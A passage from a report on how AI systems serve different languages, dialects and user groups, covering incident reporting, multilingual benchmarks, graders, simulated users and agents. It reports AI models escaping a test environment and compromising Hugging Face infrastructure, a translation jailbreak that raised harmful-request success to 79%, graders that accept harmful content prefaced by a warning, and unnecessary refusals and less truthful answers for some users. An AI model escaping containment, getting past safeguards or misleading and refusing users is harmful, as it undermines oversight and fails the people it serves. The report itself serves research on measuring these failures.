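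The reporting duty may also miss important events. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, argue that this incident was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be. If the law might not cover an event that serious, it is unlikely to cover a voice assistant that misunderstands one dialect.

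### Who has to act

A developer can repair the system but may keep an embarrassing finding to itself. A hospital can't rewrite the software it buys, but it can warn staff, press the supplier for a repair or stop using the product. A charity or researcher can usually only publicize the failure or go to court. YouTube responded publicly to Mozilla's study but never disclosed whether it had changed its algorithm because of the findings.

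Requiring companies to answer complaints may not lead to wider changes. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards people's complaints to their banks, which have to respond but can settle each case without fixing the cause. Academics have found troubling patterns in the complaints, but *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* reports that no enforcement or legislation is known to have resulted from them.

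One developer's process shows how to follow up every report. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) describes Hyperscribe, another AI note-taker for doctors. Over about three months in 2025, staff linked each of more than 107 comments to an investigation and recorded the outcome. Some led to repairs and others to feature requests. In one case, one patient's data had contaminated another's record, and the cause was still unclear. Staff could also conclude that the system had worked as designed and the doctor had expected something else. That conclusion is sometimes right, but a developer could also use it to dismiss a failure that affects only a few people. Outsiders could check for this by comparing how often staff close reports from each group without a repair.

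Even a clear finding can change little if nobody has to act on it, as when UK police chiefs went back to the lower threshold. An organisation can reduce this risk by deciding before release who will receive findings, how large a gap requires a response, when that response is due and what happens if the deadline passes. If an update made one group's results worse, the obvious default is to restore the previous version.

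### Cost, privacy and false reports

Running a reporting system costs money even before anyone investigates the reports. The FDA's old platforms handled about 6 million reports a year and cost about $37 million to operate, or roughly $6 per report. Random checks can be cheaper for a large company than expected, because the number needed depends on the number of groups. Checking 300 cases from each of 20 groups takes 6,000 checks, whether the product has a million users or a billion. The burden is heavier for small developers and for outside groups such as UberCheats, a browser extension that checked couriers' pay and no longer exists.

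The privacy objection is strongest against random checks, which may involve strangers listening to private conversations or reading medical records. A developer can ask for permission first, but refusals can distort the sample, as they can with a recruited panel. Comparing each group's share of reports with its share of users requires much less data. The administrator needs only each reporter's group and a rough estimate of that group's share of users, which an anonymous survey can provide.

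People who fear the consequences of complaining may be more willing to report anonymously. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that some reporting systems allow anonymous or confidential reports for this reason. But an investigator can't ask an anonymous person follow-up questions, and makers of medical devices already struggle to get details from people they can contact. A union or clinic that knows the person's name can keep it confidential and pass on the investigator's questions.

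People can also send false reports. Suppose a system has received 500 reports, 25 of them from a group that makes up 5% of users. Adding 28 false reports attributed to that group would raise its share above 10%, although a sequential test would need more before it raised an alarm. Hiding a real problem takes more false reports. If the group had sent 87 of the 500 reports, it would take more than 370 false reports attributed to other groups to bring its share below 10%.

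Requiring proof that the reporter used the system would stop many of these reports, but it would also exclude people who never used it, such as those a police search wrongly matched. A better safeguard is to respond to an alarm by checking a random sample of the group's cases. The sample should show no unusual error rate if the reports were false, and it gives the developer a measurement that doesn't depend on who complained.

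## General-purpose models and agents

Most of the systems described so far do one job. A chatbot built on a language model takes almost any question from anyone who can type. An agent, which is a language model connected to tools such as email or a web browser, also acts on its answers. As these systems become more capable, they could serve unseen groups better or worse.

Broad training might shrink the gaps between groups. A model that reasons well and has learned from text in many languages should apply what it learned from one group to another, as the chest X-ray model did between age groups. If so, newer and larger models should have smaller gaps, even on tasks nobody tuned them for.

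The opposite prediction is that failures will become rarer, more fluent and harder to notice, while tasks and users become too numerous for any test plan to cover. Gaps would then close on established benchmarks but remain on newer and longer tasks. Rarer failures take more testers to find, and 40 groups, 50 kinds of task and 20 languages make 40,000 combinations. Testing each combination with 14 people, enough to find only common failures, would take 560,000 people. Both predictions can be partly right, because a group can have fewer failures than before while the remaining ones get harder to find.

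### Short questions and long tasks

On exam-style questions, the best models now do nearly as well in other languages as in English. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* reports each model's score on Global-MMLU, a translated test, as a percentage of its English score. Claude Fable 5.2 reaches 98.5% in Yoruba. In 2024, GPT-4o's Yoruba score on a different translated test was 69% of its English score. Anthropic's smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 reaches only 87.0%, so the gap is still noticeable for people who use a cheaper model. Anthropic's scores also exclude up to 1.7% of the questions, because safety filters blocked them or the model didn't answer. That share is about as large as Fable's remaining gap.

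The gap between a model's scores in English and in other languages can be a misleading measure of progress, because a model that gets only 10% right in English can't have a gap of more than 10 points. *Are Multilingual Models Improving?* (Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues, 2026) therefore estimates what share of a model's success in the original language carries over to translations of the same questions. Across 20 models, the median share rose from 0.90 in older models to 0.97 in newer ones on school mathematics, and from 0.75 to 0.93 on a broader test of knowledge and reasoning. The paper found no such progress on facts from Wikipedia articles that exist in only one language. Some of the improvement could come from newer models having seen the questions in training.

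Translation into languages with little digital text is improving unevenly. On the hard part of *M-GATE* (2026), the score for Fijian rose from 0.41 out of 1 with Claude Opus 4.6 to 0.62 with the later Claude Fable 5, but the score for Quechua rose only from 0.60 to 0.63. In *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash averaged 93 points on languages with plenty of digital text and 79 on those with little.

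Gaps are larger when a model has to carry out a whole task. Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues (2026), in *OmnilingualGAIA2*, translated an agent benchmark into ten widely spoken languages, including Hindi, Japanese and Spanish. The agent works on a simulated phone with email, a calendar and other apps, and gets three attempts at each task. These are the shares of tasks that each agent solved at least once:

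| Agent | English | Average of ten other languages | Other languages as a share of English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 82.7% | 73.6% | 89% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.4% | 58.5% | 86% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.2% | 53.4% | 86% |
| Kimi 2.6 | 66.5% | 54.2% | 82% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 63.3% | 51.4% | 81% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 62.2% | 50.2% | 81% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B | 56.6% | 38.2% | 67% |

People usually ask once, and on a single attempt Claude's gap was 14.0 points instead of 9.1. When all three attempts had to succeed, the gap was 17.5 points. Claude could often do the task in another language, but less reliably.

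Caciolai and colleagues used an AI system to diagnose Claude's failures. It attributed 55% of the 14-point gap to the agent, 35% to faulty translation of the task and 10% to the grading. Human reviewers agreed with 128 of the 140 diagnoses they checked. By the system's estimate, about 8 points would reflect a real difference in how well the agent works.

Caciolai and colleagues also report that the gap between English and the other languages widens with model size. Among four Qwen 3.5 models, it grew from 8.1 points in the weakest to 12.7 in the strongest. But the stronger models also did better in English. The published averages imply that the four models solved 55%, 62%, 62% and 60% as many tasks in the other languages as in English, so scale didn't close the gap, but it didn't clearly widen it in relative terms.

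Bajpai and colleagues expect larger gaps between English and other languages on long tasks because small errors compound. An agent that loses 1% relative to English at each step would keep 89% of its English performance after 12 steps (0.99^12). The agent results are consistent with this argument but don't prove it. GPT-5.4 used about a fifth more tool calls in languages other than English, but the increase was no larger on the tasks where its accuracy fell.

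### Safety in other languages

In 2023, people could easily get around a chatbot's safeguards by translating a dangerous request into a language with little digital text. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes how Yong, Menghini and Bach used this method to raise the success rate of such requests on one widely used model from under 1% to 79%.

Some newer models show the opposite pattern. *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which some leading models gave harmful answers more often in English than in languages with less digital text. That research attributes part of this difference to weaker models' limited ability in those languages. On the 1,235 dangerous tasks in *ROK-FORTRESS* itself, models gave less harmful help in Korean than in English. Part of that gap came from the elaborate tricks in the requests, which may work best in English.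 With plain requests, the gap was small for closed models and reversed for open ones, whose weights anyone can download.

Open models can also seem unsafe in a language because they handle it poorly. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) compares how four open models respond to 100 harmful requests in English and Somali. Three of them mostly produced off-topic or incoherent text in Somali, so their low refusal rate doesn't mean that they gave dangerous help. Such responses suggest that these models would also be of little use to a Somali speaker with a harmless question.

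Models now rarely refuse ordinary questions. In *HealMed* (2026), GPT-4o declined 1.5% of medical questions in Swahili and 2.0% in Zulu, but none in English. GPT-5.4 declined 0.06% across all nine languages, and Gemini 3 Flash declined none.

National AI safety institutes from Singapore, Japan, Kenya, the UK and elsewhere have run joint tests. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of two older open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English but stayed within about 10 to 15% of the English results. On privacy, the models did worse in English than in several other languages. The choice of model sometimes mattered more than the language. In Kiswahili, for example, the two models' results differed by up to 31 percentage points.

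*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) later tested two agents in nine languages, with 156 tasks per language about fraud and leaks of private information. On average, one agent handled 46% of tasks safely and the other 23%. The first agent did better in English than in the other languages, but the second did not. With this many tasks, a difference between two languages of less than about 11 percentage points could plausibly be due to chance.

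A country can also take part in a test without deciding what it measures. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out that Kenya did not choose the models or define the measures in the first of these tests, and that the records do not show it had the right to. For the agent test, Kenya wrote ten of the fraud tasks.

### Dialect, education and fluency

Models can also treat people differently within one language. Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave language models text in African American English and in standard American English, and compared the traits that the models associated with the writers. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) reports that the models' associations with the dialect were more negative than any human stereotypes about African Americans recorded since the 1930s, although they were fairly positive when the text named the race. Larger models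 were no better. Training on human feedback improved what models wrote openly about race but left the hidden associations in place, so a test of only their open statements about race would have shown progress.

*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and C., 2026) reports the same kind of bias when models judged tweets with matching meanings. The bias was worse when a model compared two tweets directly, which is closer to what a recruiter's software does with two applicants. Further training reduced the bias for some traits when the model saw one tweet at a time, but the improvement didn't hold consistently in direct comparisons.

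Dialect doesn't always lead to worse service. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) collected more than 24,000 responses from two small open models. Stating that the user was a Black man made refusals more common, while writing the instruction in African American English or Singapore English reduced them to almost zero. The dialect prompts also drew more negative content, especially about politics and religion. But the dialect was a single sentence that the researchers wrote with a model's help ("Yo, I'ma need some help wif this"), so the result is better evidence about keywords that trigger refusals than about how models respond to people's natural writing.

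A user's described education can also affect a model's answers. For *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put short user biographies in front of 1,817 test questions. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 all gave less truthful answers to users described as less educated. Claude refused almost 11% of questions from less educated users who weren't native English speakers, against 3.61% with no biography. The other two models showed no such increase. The researchers admit that their invented biographies were caricatures. Few people introduce themselves this way, but a chatbot that remembers past conversations may hold similar details.

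Later results are mixed. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) reports fewer unnecessary refusals in most newer model families but more in newer versions of Gemma. In *Who's Asking?* (2025), a model declined to answer a retiree's question about Parkinson's disease but answered it correctly when the prompt didn't describe the user. Neither study repeats the 2024 experiment, so they can't show whether the gap in Claude has closed.

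Writing less fluent English has a small measured effect on the quality of a model's answers. *Lost in Translation* (2026) used 190,911 prompts and 34 open models. Each one-point drop on a four-point fluency scale was associated with a drop of 0.04 to 0.14 points in answer quality on a five-point scale, or at most about 0.4 points from the top of the fluency scale to the bottom. Spelling and grammar mistakes mattered less than word choice and how the prompt was organised. *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that second-language English and typing errors together usually lowered performance more than either did alone.

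Switching to another model may not help people whose writing style gets poor results. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) found that writing styles that got poor results from one model on a question-answering test tended to get poor results from the others too, with a correlation of 0.84.

### Models that grade other models

Developers can't pay people to read millions of answers, so they often have a language model grade them. A grader that is weak in a language misses many of the errors in it. Suppose a chatbot gets 5% of its English answers and 20% of its Telugu answers wrong, and the grader catches 90% of the English errors and 20% of the Telugu ones. The developer will see error rates of 4.5% in English and 4% in Telugu, and conclude that Telugu speakers get slightly better service.

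The joint tests show that graders have this kind of weakness. In the chatbot test, the grader disagreed with human reviewers on 18.9% of Japanese answers and 15.0% of Telugu ones, most often because it accepted an answer that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful content. In the agent test, two graders disagreed with human reviewers on 15 to 41% of tasks, with the highest rates mostly in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. They were usually too lenient, though both were stricter than the human reviewers in Mandarin.

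Lee and colleagues measured how closely AI graders agreed with people, on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.80 on the English tasks and 0.65 on the same tasks in Korean. A Korean model, HyperCLOVA X, fell from 0.71 to 0.61. The comparison used only 97 tasks, but nearly every grader they tried did worse on the Korean translations.

Graders can be good enough if somebody checks them. Caciolai and colleagues noticed that their grader's instructions contained only English examples, which could lead it to mark correct answers in other languages as wrong. After they rewrote the instructions, its agreement with human verdicts was at least 0.89 in every language on the text it judged. They checked it on translated records, so the figure may not hold for text that agents write directly in Turkish or Hindi. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge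 in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reviews studies that skipped such checks, including one on Arabic that relied on a method tested only in English.

### Models that stand in for users

Developers often test a conversational agent by having another model play the customer. The simulated customer reflects the people whose writing that second model learned from. Haq and Saldías cite an estimate by Deas and colleagues that African American English makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major training datasets.

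*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with real people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, who chatted with a shopping agent built on GPT-4o to return goods or change orders. The researchers chose 18 tasks, three at each of six levels of difficulty, on which simulated users' success rates ranged from 0 to 100% and averaged 50%. Real users who spoke standard American English succeeded 50.6% of the time, and speakers of African American English 39.4%. A developer who relied on the simulation would have been about right on average for the first group but would have overestimated the second group's success rate by about 11 percentage points.

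Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, though the African American English group had only 22 people. The overall gap between dialects remained after the researchers accounted for education and experience with AI. They found no significant differences between countries. The study can't show whether the agent misunderstood the dialect or the two groups approached the tasks differently. GPT-4o is also an old model now.

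Simulated users were more polite than real ones and asked more questions. Changing the model that simulated the customer raised the same agent's success rate from 67.0% to 75.9% on the full set of retail tasks, so some reported improvements in agents may only reflect an easier customer.

### When an agent acts for someone

Few tests have measured this problem in agents, so most of what follows about them is argument. Suppose a woman from Indonesia who has only one name asks an agent to book a flight, and the airline's form requires a surname. The agent could ask her what to do, enter her name twice or invent a surname. If the developer tested it only with people who have two names, nobody knows which it will do. If it fills in the form incorrectly and tells her the flight is booked, she may not discover the mistake until she gets to the airport. With a chatbot, she would at least have seen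 the bad advice before acting on it.

Documents and addresses create the same risk. An agent may have handled thousands of American driving licences in testing but no refugee travel documents, or it may reject an address without a street number. These failures occur when a person's details don't fit a form, and a developer who tests by race, sex and age could easily miss them.

Three linguists who worked with Caciolai and colleagues found some direct evidence of errors like these when they reviewed 16 tasks in detail. Mandarin, Japanese and Indonesian often don't mark whether a noun is singular or plural, which led agents to do too much. For example, an agent might cancel several meetings when given an instruction that would clearly mean one meeting in English. Agents also failed to allow for the different forms that a name can take in another script. The sample shows that such errors happen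 but is too small to show how often.

The person harmed may not be the user. If a recruiter's agent can't interpret a foreign diploma and drops the applicant, the recruiter sees only the shortlist and has no reason to complain, and the applicant doesn't know that an agent was involved. Some tasks in the joint agent test come close to this problem. In one kind, the user asks the agent to send information to a contact, but several contacts share that name, so a careful agent should ask which one. Such mix-ups would presumably be more common in communities where many people share a few surnames. The test doesn't measure whether they are, or which groups of non-users an agent harms most.

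### How existing users steer development

Developers train chatbots partly on people's preferences. Raters choose the better of two answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the chatbot to earn high predicted ratings. A preference that most raters share will dominate, and a choice between two answers doesn't record how much the difference matters to the rater.

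The reward models used to train chatbots can themselves be less reliable for some groups. According to Haq and Saldías, *Rejected Dialects* (2025) found that reward models were on average 4% less accurate on text in African American English and steered conversations towards mainstream white English. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that raters who know little about a subject may reward answers that confirm what they already believe, which would teach a model to mislead similar users.

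How people use models also shapes the safety tests. For its safety report on GPT-5.6, OpenAI tested with difficult conversations from real use because its models had nearly reached the maximum score on an older test. For the August 2026 update, OpenAI ran its safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting to capture "the vast majority of usage". Both choices are sensible, and real conversations can include groups and problems that nobody at the company would have thought to list.

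A test drawn from usage contains few examples from people who use the product little. If a group produces 0.1% of conversations, a random sample of 5,000 will include about five of them. If half the group then stops using the product, the sample will include two or three. The decline in a group's usage that Hashimoto and colleagues modelled can therefore reduce its share of the test set as well as the training data. People who are affected by the product but don't use it, such as a job applicant rejected by a recruiter's agent, will contribute no conversations to the sample.

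### Which tests and monitoring carry over

Developers can test each language separately with little change to the method, because translation gives them the same task in each one. Someone who speaks the language has to check the translations, which caused about a third of the measured gap in Claude's agent results. Developers should also report how often an agent succeeds on every attempt at a task, because counting any success in three attempts can hide unreliable service.

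Another method that suits agents is to change one detail and check whether the result changes, as researchers did with descriptions of patients. A developer can repeat a booking for a customer with a one-word name, a foreign address or an unusual identity document. The dialect studies suggest that these tests should also vary how people write, because a model can respond differently to a dialect than to a stated identity.

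No developer can test every combination of person and task, so a coverage statement has to list kinds of task as well as groups. It might show that a model has exam scores in Yoruba but that nobody has tested it as an agent in that language.

Developers who rely on graders or simulated users need to compare them with real people in every language or dialect where they use them. A small sample can be enough. If people review 200 graded answers and disagree with the grader on 15% of them, the margin of error is about five percentage points. Reviewers can also estimate what share of errors the grader catches and correct for it. In the Telugu example, dividing the reported error rate of 4.0% by the 20% catch rate gives the true error rate of 20%, as long as the grader doesn't mark correct answers as wrong.

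Random checks after release remain useful, but for agents the reviewer has to check the result as well as the conversation. An agent may tell the user that a flight is booked when the ticket has the wrong name. Counting repeated requests will miss such cases, because a user who believes the task is done doesn't try again.

Comparing a group's share of reports with its share of users doesn't work when the people harmed aren't users. For example, when recruiters use agents, nobody knows how many applicants from each group the agents have handled unless the employers keep count. Aggregated individual reporting would give applicants somewhere to report problems, but they would also need to learn that an agent was involved.

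A developer can prevent some of these failures by making the agent ask before it does anything irreversible with a form that doesn't fit the person's details. People with unusual names or documents will then have to answer more questions than everyone else, so the developer should measure that difference too.
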